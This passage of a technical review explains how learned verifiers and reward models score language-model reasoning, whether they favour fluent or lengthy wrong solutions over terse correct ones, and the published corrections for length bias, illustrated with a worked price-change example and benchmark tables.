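# How fluent but wrong reasoning misleads learned verifiers, and what this does to search over language-model outputs

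## Verifiers, search and the error in question

In work on large language models, a verifier is a learned model that scores or judges a candidate solution without access to the right answer. The candidates come from a generator, a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each partly at random. Ten runs on the same problem can therefore give ten different lines of reasoning, some of which may end in the right answer. A program can test some results, such as formal proofs, but many problems have no such test, so systems use a learned verifier to choose among the candidates.

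Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, drew five attempts per task from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of long command-line tasks. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time. Coverage, the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded, was 92.1%. When a verifier picked one of the five attempts, the system scored 86.5%. The verifier therefore gained 3.4 of the 9 percentage points available. On 5.6% of tasks, at least one attempt succeeded but the verifier picked one that failed. Kwok and colleagues consider this benchmark especially hard for verifiers because many attempts end in a state that looks plausible but is wrong.

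One suspected cause of such losses is fluency, meaning how smoothly and conventionally a text reads, whether or not it is true. If a verifier scores a smooth but faulty line of reasoning above a short correct one, the system submits the faulty one and may never finish writing the correct one. This is a hypothesis, and a verifier could just as well score long, polished text lower. Testing it requires knowing what a given verifier outputs and how the search uses that score.

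### Kinds of verifier

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set the pattern for much of the later work. They built GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution by its final answer alone, then trained a second language model to estimate the probability that a given solution to a problem is correct. A verifier trained on such labels is called an outcome reward model. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is labelled correct, which is one way training labels go wrong. A 6-billion-parameter model that sampled 100 solutions per test problem and used a verifier to choose among them slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

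A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, producing some 800,000 marks. After each step, the model they trained outputs the probability that the step is correct. To compare whole solutions, they multiplied each solution's step probabilities together. This penalises long solutions regardless of style, since ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, while three give 0.86. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, instead used the score at the last step, which has no built-in length penalty.

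A path is a line of reasoning, partial or complete, and a partial path is valid if it can still lead to a correct solution. A value model estimates how likely a partial path is to end in a right answer. Its score therefore depends on what the generator will do next, while a PRM scores the steps already written, so the two scores can differ. If the first step is correct but awkward, and this particular generator usually goes wrong from there, an accurate PRM gives a high score and an accurate value model gives a low one.

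Names are a poor guide to which of these a system uses. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained their outcome model to predict, after every step, whether the finished solution would match the reference answer, so it works as a value model partway through a solution. Snell and colleagues call their verifier a PRM, but they trained it on how often continuations from each step succeeded, and they note that its scores are value estimates. The value function in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) was trained on examples that count a step as correct only if it is logically valid and lies on the shortest known path to the answer, so a valid step off that path is labelled incorrect, as an invalid step would be.

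The last kind is the LLM judge, a language model prompted to say in words whether a solution is correct. The prompts in *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) are typical. In one, the judge sees a question and a final answer and is told not to solve the problem. It may write up to ten lines of analysis and must then answer CORRECT or INCORRECT, choosing INCORRECT if in doubt. In a second, the judge sees only the reasoning, with the final answer removed, and must decide whether it is enough to support a correct answer. Other judges give a grade, for example from 1 to 5.

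Researchers still sort verifiers roughly this way. For example, *AgentV-RL* (2026) divides its baselines into text-reasoning judges, outcome reward models and PRMs. But the kinds now overlap. The model in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes out its reasoning like a text-reasoning judge, then outputs a 0 or 1 for every step like a PRM, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Its training reward depends only on that verdict.

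### From best-of-N to tree search

The simplest way to use a verifier is best-of-N. The generator writes N complete solutions independently, the verifier scores each, and the system submits the highest-scoring one. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to a teacher who marks the scratchpads of N students and hands in the best one.

Best-of-N wastes computation, though. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, observe that it finishes every solution even when the mistake is in the first line, and that it may write the same correct opening repeatedly. A verifier that can score partial solutions lets the system abandon a solution early or return to a promising earlier point without rewriting the steps before it.

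Beam search does this in rounds. In the version that Snell and colleagues ran, with a budget of 16 and a width of 4, it would go as follows:

1. The generator writes 16 candidate first steps.
2. The verifier scores all 16.
3. The search keeps the best 4 and discards the other 12 for good.
4. The generator writes 4 continuations of each survivor, which makes 16 paths again, and the process returns to the scoring step.

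The search repeats these steps until the solutions are complete or it reaches a limit (40 rounds for Snell and colleagues), then uses the verifier's scores to choose among the finished solutions. They also tried lookahead search, a variant in which the generator writes a few steps further before the verifier scores the path, so that the score depends on where a step leads.

Best-first search keeps a single queue of paths, ordered by score, instead of working in rounds. At each step, the generator extends the top path, the verifier scores the extensions, and the search adds them to the queue by score. When the top path is complete, the search stops and submits it. The *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes an early use in GPT-f, a language model for proving theorems. The formal proof checker Metamath tested every proposed step, and the score only decided which goal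 to work on next, so a bad score could waste time but not produce a false proof. In *LLM-First Search* (2025), a prompted language model supplies the scores for the queue. No proof checker tests the steps, so a bad score can also lead the search to submit a wrong answer.

Monte Carlo tree search also grows a tree of partial paths, but it typically estimates a path's value by having the generator continue it to the end many times and averaging the results. When choosing which path to extend, it adds a bonus for branches it has seldom visited, so it still occasionally extends paths with low scores.

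### A worked example

Suppose the generator is asked for the final price of a 50-euro item after its price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The correct answer is 48 euros, since 50 × 1.2 = 60 and 60 × 0.8 = 48. The generator proposes two alternative first steps: a terse, correct one, "50 × 1.2 = 60", and a fluent, wrong one, "The price goes up by 20% and then comes down by the same 20%, so the two changes cancel." The scores below are invented for illustration.

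| Turn | Path taken from the top | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the bare problem | "the two changes cancel" (0.80); "50 × 1.2 = 60" (0.55) |
| 2 | "the two changes cancel" | "the two changes cancel, so the price is 50 euros" (0.90, complete); "50 × 1.2 = 60" (0.55) |
| 3 | "the two changes cancel, so the price is 50 euros" | "50 × 1.2 = 60" (0.55); the search stops and submits 50 |

The generator never wrote "60 × 0.8 = 48", so the verifier could not compare 48 with 50. The verifier might have given the finished correct solution a score of 0.95. Best-of-N with one correct and one incorrect solution in the pool would have shown whether it did, and so would beam search with a width of two. Beam search with a width of one would have discarded the correct path after the first step.

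*Foundations of Large Language Models* warns that an inaccurate verifier can mislead a search through false acceptance, where it passes a wrong solution or step, and false pruning, where the search drops a valid path because the verifier scored it too low. The example contains both errors. In best-first search, false acceptance leads to false pruning because the wrong path's high score ends the search while the correct path is still waiting in the queue, even though nothing has deleted it.

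The stopping rule might seem partly to blame. *Best-First Beam Search* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) showed that a search can safely stop at the first complete path provided that scores never rise as a path grows, because no path left in the queue can then overtake it. The invented scores break this condition, since the wrong path's score rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and the correct path's score could have risen too.

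Repairing the condition doesn't correct the answer, however. If we treat the numbers as probabilities for single steps and multiply them, as Lightman and colleagues do, the wrong path finishes at 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. The correct path starts at 0.55 and can only fall, so stopping is provably safe. The system still submits 50, because the guarantee covers only finding the path with the highest score, and the verifier scores the wrong path higher than the correct one.

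### Ranking and accepting

That search used the scores only to rank, so only their order mattered, and subtracting 0.3 from every score would not have changed the search. Best-of-N and beam search work the same way. A system can also use a verifier to accept or reject outputs, either by comparing a score with a threshold or by taking a judge's verdict as final. The level of the score then matters. In the price example, a threshold of 0.5 would pass both first steps, while a threshold of 0.85 would reject both but pass the finished wrong solution.

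Some searches mix the two. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, ran best-first search for an agent that carries out tasks on realistic copies of websites. The queue ranks the pages the agent could go to, but the search ends only when a page scores at or above a threshold, or when 20 pages have been scored. The agent then goes to the best page found. With GPT-4o, this raised the success rate on one benchmark from 18.9% to 26.4%. In the price example, a threshold of 0.95 would have kept the search from stopping at 50. The search would have continued with the 0.55 path and could have reached 48.

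Using a verifier to accept or reject answers can reduce errors in a way that ranking them cannot. Uesato and colleagues' best system got 12.7% of final answers wrong, but only 2.7% when it could decline to answer 30% of the questions. Declining the right questions requires scores that are comparable across problems, while ranking requires only the right order within each problem.

A verifier that fails as an acceptance test can also still hold useful information for ranking. Kwok and colleagues examined two attempts to speed up a database query, only one of which had included a check of its output against the original query on the real database. In 100 runs, a judge grading from 1 to 5 gave both attempts the same grade 88 times and graded the correct one higher 12 times. Breaking the ties at random would have picked the correct attempt about 56 times in total. When Kwok and colleagues used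 the probabilities the model assigned to all five grades, instead of only the most probable grade, the correct attempt came out ahead 69 times, and 77 times on a 20-point scale. The judge had noted the missing check in its written reasoning, but hedged as though it were minor, and the five-point grade was too coarse to reflect the difference.

### Three errors that look alike

A verifier might give the wrong first step 0.80 and the correct one 0.55 because its scoring is shallow, which researchers have suspected since the first verifiers. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and suggested that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics. Lightman and colleagues deliberately collected what they call "convincing wrong-answer solutions", where "convincing" means only that their PRM scored the solution highly. We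 know from such a solution that the verifier made a mistake somewhere, but not why. Talk of verifiers "falling for" fluent reasoning tends to conflate three causes.

A verifier may score text higher just because it is longer or smoother. To test for this, an experimenter rewords a solution without changing its steps or answer. For example, "50 × 1.2 = 60" becomes "A rise of 20% means multiplying by 1.2, so the price goes from 50 to 60 euros." If the score rises from 0.55 towards 0.80, the change in wording caused the increase.

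Alternatively, a verifier with no bias towards length or polish may still miss a fault inside well-formed text. Testing for this requires keeping the style fixed while introducing an error into the reasoning. Another test is to replace the fluent wording of the wrong step with "+20% − 20% = 0". If the verifier still gives it 0.80, the problem is its handling of percentages rather than the fluent wording. Such faults are harder to catch because each step fits the steps just before it, even if an earlier premise is false. For example, "So the price is 50 euros" follows from the false premise "the two changes cancel".

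The remaining possibility is that the verifier accepts an answer more readily because some explanation comes with it. To test this, an experimenter can show the verifier the same answer, "50 euros", with and without the sentence about cancelling. The test needs wrong answers as well as right ones, because a verifier that accepts more right answers when given an explanation has simply improved. *To Mix or To Merge* uses paired prompts, one with the answer alone and one with the reasoning alone, which suggests that an experimenter can easily control what a judge sees.

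A result on one of these errors does not carry over to the others. A length penalty might correct the first without making the verifier any better at catching mistakes with percentages. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks should test separately whether a verifier can tell right final answers from wrong ones and whether it can find the faulty step, because these are different abilities.

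A low score on a terse path may also be accurate. If the 0.55 comes from a value model, the generator may in fact reach the right answer from "50 × 1.2 = 60" only 55% of the time. To show that the score reflects a bias against terse text, an experimenter has to run continuations from that step and count how many finish correctly.

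## How training can teach a verifier to reward fluent text

Training moves a verifier's scores towards the labels it receives. This can teach the verifier to reward fluent text if some labels are wrong and the errors favour fluent text over terse text. Researchers have documented many wrong labels, but there is much less evidence that the errors favour fluency. Most of that evidence comes from judges of chat responses, not verifiers of reasoning.

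### Right answers from wrong steps

Outcome labels mark a solution as correct if it reaches the right answer, even through faulty reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier to predict correctness after every token. As *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) explains, this kind of training copies the solution's single label to every position. When a flawed solution reaches the right answer, the verifier is therefore trained on each of its flawed steps as an example of good reasoning.

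Uesato and colleagues give the example of a model asked how many face masks a man uses every two days. The model correctly works out that he uses 6 a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12, which is the right answer.

Solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step are rare on easy problems and common on hard ones. *ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Among solutions with a right final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K's grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH's competition problems, and 51.8% on Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems.

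Lightman and colleagues tested whether labeling solutions by their final answers harms the verifier. They trained small verifiers on identical solutions and changed only the labels, which came either from checking the final answer or from a large process reward model's assessment of the whole solution. Verifiers trained on the process reward model's labels were noticeably better at best-of-N selection. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to better labels for solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

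More reassuringly, Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome-trained model agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with labels based on the final answer, the kind it was trained on. They suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer internally. But they tested this on GSM8K, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers, and they warn that the result may be specific to that domain. I don't expect it to hold on problems where half the right answers rest on a wrong step.

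None of this shows that outcome labels favour fluent text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions with correct final answers for flaws. One type of flaw they counted was skipping essential steps. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B gave the answer to a competition problem without any intermediate calculation. Final-answer labels mark that terse solution as correct too. The effect of these labels on style depends on whether fluent or terse solutions are more common among the training examples that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

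### Labels from sampled continuations

Paying people to label each step is expensive, so many process reward models learn from Monte Carlo labels instead. A generator continues the solution several times from a given step, and a program counts how many continuations reach the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used eight continuations per step. A "hard" label marks the step correct if any of the eight succeeds, while a "soft" label is the share that succeed.

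In the example of the 50-euro item whose price rises and then falls by 20%, the generator might produce eight continuations from the wrong step, "the two changes cancel". Five answer 50, but the other three correct the error by applying the second 20% to 60 euros, and reach 48. The false step then gets a hard label of "correct" and a soft label of 0.375.

Suppose a weaker generator continues from the correct, terse step "50 × 1.2 = 60". It usually subtracts 20% of 50 instead of 20% of 60, and all eight continuations fail. Both labels are 0, although the step is correct. If this generator succeeds on 20% of continuations, all eight will still fail by chance about 17% of the time (0.8⁸), and the hard label will be wrong. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that repeating the procedure could give a different count, so a verifier trained to match the observed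 share may be fitting noise.

Hard labels are often wrong. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared them with human step labels, using seven generators from the Qwen2.5 family. The hard labels matched the human labels only 61% to 67% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter generator did no better than the small ones. When Xie and colleagues used a language model to find continuations that explicitly corrected the step, and counted those as failures, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71%, so self-correction accounts for only part of the noise.

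Using a stronger generator changes the type of labeling error. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *SCAN* that labels marking correct steps as wrong were concentrated on problems the generator rarely solves. Labels that missed an error were concentrated on problems the generator usually solves when it was a Qwen mathematics model, the stronger of the two they compared, because that model can correct the mistake and still solve the problem.

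To measure how this affects the verifier, Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different sets of labels and tested each version on *ProcessBench*. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of how often the verifier locates the first error in a faulty solution and how often it passes a fully correct one.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | First errors located, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions passed, Omni-MATH | Average F1, all four problem sets |
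|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | the same 860,000 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |

The comparison between Monte Carlo and judge labels is the cleanest, since the solutions are the same. Besides being too lenient, the Monte Carlo verifier rejects almost half of the fully correct Omni-MATH solutions, which a search would then wrongly prune. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where both methods agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the data remained. The problem persists in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), where a PRM trained on pseudo-labels has a very low F1 on *ProcessBench*.

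Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, and the verifier got worse as the threshold rose. Requiring four successes out of eight would correct the label on "the two changes cancel". But a likely reason for the decline is that a strict threshold also marks as wrong many correct steps from which the generator struggles to finish the solution.

Noisy Monte Carlo labels demonstrably produce worse verifiers, but the link to fluency is again an inference. A generator may reach the right answer more often from steps that resemble its own writing, in which case a terse step would get a lower label than a wordy one with the same content. Testing this would require rewording a step and counting the successful continuations from each version. Some errors caused by noisy labels clearly have nothing to do with style. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a solution converts two base-3 numbers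 to base 10 in consecutive steps with nearly identical wording. Both conversions are correct, but the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scored the first 90.8 out of 100 and the second 40.3.

### Length in human preferences

Reward models for chat assistants usually learn from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Training widens the gap between the preferred response's score and the other's. If people tend to choose the longer response, the model can reduce its training error by rewarding length, regardless of content.

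In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) present a causal graph in which length is a confounder. Length is correlated with the content people care about, and it also influences the learned reward. When they scored 4,000 outputs with a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, longer outputs got higher scores.

That correlation could partly reflect real quality, since a longer answer may be more helpful. To reduce it, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model together with a much smaller one, and added noise to the small model's input so that it would mostly pick up length. They then discarded the small model. The remaining model's scores were spread more evenly across lengths, which suggests that a good part of the original correlation came from using length as a shortcut.

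This is the best-supported way for a surface feature to enter the labels, but it applies to models trained on preferences. A verifier trained only on final answers or step labels gets no such signal from those labels. Not all current judges show the bias, either. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four and found no length bias in one, Skywork. Controlled edits are needed to determine whether verifiers of mathematical reasoning reward length.

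### Familiar text

Many verifiers begin as generators. Uesato and colleagues initialised their outcome model from the fine-tuned generator's parameters, and Cobbe and colleagues kept training their verifier to predict text while it learned to judge solutions. A model trained this way encodes detailed information about which text is likely, and it could score a solution highly because its text is likely.

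The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used 33,000 dialogues, each with two responses and a human verdict. GPT-4 agreed with the human verdict 94.5% of the time when people preferred its own response over another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other response.

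Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they looked for the cause of self-preference in open models. Four of the six original open judges favoured the lower-perplexity response more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models added later. For most judges, it made little difference whether the judge had written the response. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges favour their own text because it is familiar.

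The comparison with humans helps, because people may also prefer predictable text for good reasons. But the evidence is still only a correlation, and it comes from open-ended chat, where most questions have no single right answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple measures of self-preference can mix bias with real differences in quality. Familiarity also explains only part of what judges do. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied a judge choosing between answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between the judge's preference and the difference in perplexity, which corresponds to roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At equal differences in perplexity, the judge was still more inclined to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese.

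There is not yet good evidence that this carries over to reasoning verifiers. Cobbe and colleagues found that also training the verifier to predict text made it strictly better at choosing solutions, so learning which text is likely helped on balance in that case. Familiar text also need not be fluent. To a model trained on mathematics, "50 × 1.2 = 60" may be more predictable than a sentence about percentages. Familiarity is the only criterion, however, when a beam search ranks paths by the generator's own perplexity.

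### Steps that follow from a false premise

A process reward model (PRM) receives all the earlier steps as input when it scores a new one. If it mainly checks whether the new step follows from them, it will give "So the price is 50 euros" a high score after "the two changes cancel", even if the changes don't cancel.

Whether training discourages this depends on how the steps after the first error are handled in the training data. Uesato and colleagues labelled all of them incorrect, a convention that *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) also describes. This trains the verifier to give low scores to steps that build on an earlier mistake. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first error, and Zhang and colleagues removed the later steps from their data, so their verifiers were not directly trained to score valid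 deductions from false premises. This matters little if the verifier catches the first error, because one low score lowers the product of the step scores. If it misses that error, it has not been trained to recognize the later steps that depend on it as wrong.

Xie and colleagues show a case. The problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly finds 3 × 7 × 481, then treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100. It gave 86.7 to the next step, which names 481 as the largest prime factor, and 58.9 to the final answer of 484. (The right answer is 40.)

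Local coherence may explain these scores, but noisy labels could also produce them, since a generator can still recover a step or two after the mistake. Xie and colleagues' final PRM, trained on cleaned labels, gave the same three steps 35.8, 41.2 and 26.9. It also sees every earlier step when it scores, so seeing those steps does not by itself cause the fault. One example can't show how often the fault occurs, and the role of local coherence remains an inference.

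### Weak ability as an alternative

In all of these explanations, the fault lies in the training signal, but a verifier could favour fluent text even if every label were right. Suppose that 70% of smooth solutions in the training data are correct and 50% of terse ones are. A verifier that cannot do the arithmetic and can judge only style minimises its training error by scoring smooth solutions 0.7 and terse ones 0.5. Those scores match the data, but they rank a smooth wrong solution above a terse right one. Wataoka and colleagues raise a related possibility for judges, which is that high-perplexity text may come from subjects the judge does not fully understand.

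One way to separate the two explanations is to keep the model fixed and change its training. Ding and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. As a prompted judge, it passed 88% to 100% of correct solutions, depending on the problem set, but located only 7% to 16% of first errors, for an average F1 of 19.9. Training on denoised Monte Carlo labels raised this to 59.1. The labels came from models no larger than the one being trained, so the low starting score did not reflect a limit on what a model of that size could learn. Xie and colleagues raised a PRM's F1 from 30.4 to 44.3 by removing self-corrected continuations from its labels, and to 57.4 by also revising labels during training.

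A verifier's accuracy also depends on the ability of the underlying model. Zhang and colleagues' best recipe gave an F1 of 73.5 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 78.3 with a 72-billion-parameter one. In the same comparison, o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.9 as a prompted judge, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o.

On harder problems, labels are noisier and verifiers are weaker, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. The Monte Carlo verifier's F1 fell from 74.0 on GSM8K to 19.8 on Omni-MATH, and either explanation could account for that. The F1 of the verifier trained on human labels also fell, from 68.2 to 44.3. Noise from lucky answers or failed continuations can't explain that drop, because people judged the steps directly. Limited ability is a more plausible cause, although the human labels covered only MATH problems, so unfamiliar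 material may have contributed. Deleting the question from the verifier's input is a more direct test, because a verifier that scores solutions just as well without the question cannot be working out the answer.

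## Experiments that change only length and wording

To show that a verifier prefers fluent text, an experimenter has to score the same solution in different wordings. Counting the verifier's mistakes is not enough. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), for example, argues that PRMs often score plausible but wrong steps highly, partly because training on skewed step labels leads them to reward fluency and local plausibility. But a PRM that gives many wrong steps high scores may give all steps high scores. Three studies measured the effect of length more directly, and their results differ even on its direction.

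### Longer steps, higher scores

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened every step in solutions to problems from MATH500 (competition mathematics) and GSM-Plus (variations on grade-school problems). They either repeated the step word for word or had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite it more verbosely. They told the model to keep the number of steps the same and leave any mistakes in place. People compared 300 rewrites with the originals and found that 95.3% kept the meaning. When the same PRM scored both versions, it consistently gave the longer steps higher scores.

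Zheng and colleagues show this result as a plot, without an average difference, so the size of the effect is hard to state. Their selection test gives a rougher measure. For each problem, the PRM chose among eight original solutions and eight lengthened versions. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the MATH500 solutions, a PRM trained on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels chose solutions averaging 556 tokens, and 44.8% of them were correct. With CoLD, the correction Zheng and colleagues propose, its choices averaged 313 tokens, and 49.2% were correct.

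Noisy labels are probably not the main cause of the length bias. Of the four uncorrected PRMs, Zhang and colleagues' model selected the longest solutions, at 595 tokens, even though it was trained on data where Monte Carlo labels and an LLM judge agreed. Math-Shepherd, trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels, selected the shortest, at 459.

The experiment also does not show whether the PRMs respond to length or to fluency. A repeated step is longer but no more fluent, while a rewritten step may also be more fluent. Comparing the two gains would help separate the causes, but the published plot covers only the rewritten steps. Zheng and colleagues treat fluency as a minor influence, but they base this on Shen and colleagues' earlier work on chat reward models and did not measure it themselves.

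### How CoLD corrects the scores

CoLD has three parts. The simplest is a length penalty, which lowers a step's score for every token it contains. At the setting that worked best, the penalty subtracted 0.01 points for every 100 tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The second part is a bias estimator, a small language model that reads the step and estimates how much its wordiness inflates the score. The estimator could learn to recognise correct steps instead, which would defeat its purpose, so Zheng and colleagues scramble its input. They shift each token's number in the vocabulary at random by up to five, which changes many of the words but keeps the length the same. Without the scrambling, accuracy fell from 49.2% to 47.2% on MATH500 and from 73.8% to 71.4% on GSM-Plus.

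The corrected score of a step is

*b* × (*r* − *c*) − *αℓ*

where *r* is the PRM's score, *b* is the estimator's output (between 0 and 1), *c* is a constant, *ℓ* is the step's length in tokens and *α* is the penalty per token. A value of 1.1 for *c* worked well with all three main generators. Since *r* never exceeds 1, the bracket is then always negative, and a higher *b* lowers the score.

In the price example, the PRM gives the fluent wrong step 0.80 and the terse correct one 0.55. If the estimator outputs 0.5 for the fluent step and 0.25 for the terse one, then, ignoring the small length penalty, the fluent step gets 0.5 × (0.80 − 1.1) = −0.15 and the terse step gets 0.25 × (0.55 − 1.1) ≈ −0.14, so the terse step moves ahead. It would also have moved ahead if it had been the wrong one, because the correction doesn't check the arithmetic.

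The third part is joint training. The PRM and the estimator learn together from the same step labels by minimising

*L* = *L*<sub>CE</sub> + 0.1 *ρ*<sub>r</sub>² − 0.5 *ρ*<sub>b</sub>²

The first term is the error when the product of *r* and *b* is used to predict whether a step is correct. The other two use the correlations of step length with the PRM's score (*ρ*<sub>r</sub>) and with the estimator's output (*ρ*<sub>b</sub>). Training therefore pushes information about length out of the PRM and into the estimator. The labels may favour wordy steps, so the two models learn to jointly fit the labels, and the system subtracts the estimated bias only when it scores new solutions.

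Zheng and colleagues tested the parts separately. These are averages over MATH500 and GSM-Plus, with solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct:

| Parts in use | Correct choices | Average length chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 440 |
| Length penalty | 58.2% | 398 |
| Bias estimator | 58.2% | 414 |
| Penalty and estimator | 60.1% | 315 |
| Estimator and joint training | 60.7% | 366 |
| All three | 61.5% | 258 |

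A lengthened solution almost always has the same correctness as its original, so swapping one for the other can't raise accuracy. The gain must come from choosing different solutions. In some cases, the uncorrected PRM may have made the error in question by preferring a long wrong solution to a short correct one. But joint training can change the PRM in other ways, and the length penalty alone added only 0.3 points. A much stronger penalty cut the average length on MATH500 to 223 tokens and accuracy to 38.8%, so choosing shorter solutions does not in itself raise accuracy.

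The gains also varied by generator. CoLD raised MATH500 accuracy from 85.2% to 90.4% with Qwen3-Next-80B, but only from 37.0% to 37.2% with the weaker MetaMath-Mistral-7B. Accuracy with MetaMath-Mistral-7B fell from 43.2% to 42.0% when the penalty and estimator were added to another PRM, EurusPRM, without retraining it. On *ProcessBench*, the jointly trained PRM had an average F1 of 60.9, compared with 56.5 for the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels. Those solutions had not been padded, so CoLD's benefit does not seem limited to artificially lengthened text.

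### Newer reward models that penalise padding

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the opposite effect in four of five reward models. Unlike PRMs, these models score whole responses and learn mainly from preferences between responses. The oldest is OpenAssistant's 2023 model, built on the language model DeBERTa. The other four are recent models from Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), including the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

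For each GSM8K problem, Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 100 solutions, then picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average). The same model then rewrote the correct solution to an average of 477 words. Each reward model chose between the incorrect solution and one of the two correct versions.

Fein and colleagues lengthened only the correct solution, so the verbose condition compares a long correct solution with a fairly short wrong one. The fluency hypothesis concerns the reverse case, a long wrong solution and a shorter correct one. The table shows how often each model chose the correct solution, before and after a correction described below.

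| Reward model | Concise correct | Verbose correct | Concise, after correction | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa performs at chance when the solutions are of similar length. It reaches 83.7% in the verbose condition because it prefers longer solutions, and there the correct solution is the longer one. The other four models choose the correct solution 7.5 to 25 percentage points less often when it is verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to overcorrection by the developers, who had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Some of the drop may be justified, though, because a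 small model wrote the longer versions and could have introduced mistakes.

The penalty on padding also seems to matter little when solutions differ in length naturally. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, then correlated the solutions' scores with their lengths within each problem. The average correlation was between −0.02 and 0.03 for the four newer models and 0.30 for DeBERTa.

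### Removing a length direction

The correction works on the model's internal representation. Before a reward model outputs a score, it encodes the whole text as a vector **h**, a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues average these vectors over the verbose correct solutions, subtract the average over the concise correct ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction **p** that separates verbose text from concise text. For each new text, they replace **h** with

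**h′** = **h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**

which removes the part of **h** that points along **p**. In two dimensions, if **p** is (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The model then computes its score from **h′** as usual.

The procedure can be applied without first finding out whether a model rewards or penalises length. If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in **h**, with weights **w**, removing the direction **p** lowers the score by (**p** · **h**)(**w** · **p**). The factor **w** · **p** is positive if the model rewards movement along the direction and negative if it penalises it, so the same formula works in both cases.

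The correction raised Skywork-Qwen-8B's accuracy on verbose correct solutions from 71.0% to 81.4%, with almost no change on concise ones. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to 46.6%, which confirms that it had been choosing by length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

It helped less with best-of-64 on GSM8K, where average accuracy over the five models rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points, as one would expect if their scores barely depended on natural differences in length.

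### Hesitant wording

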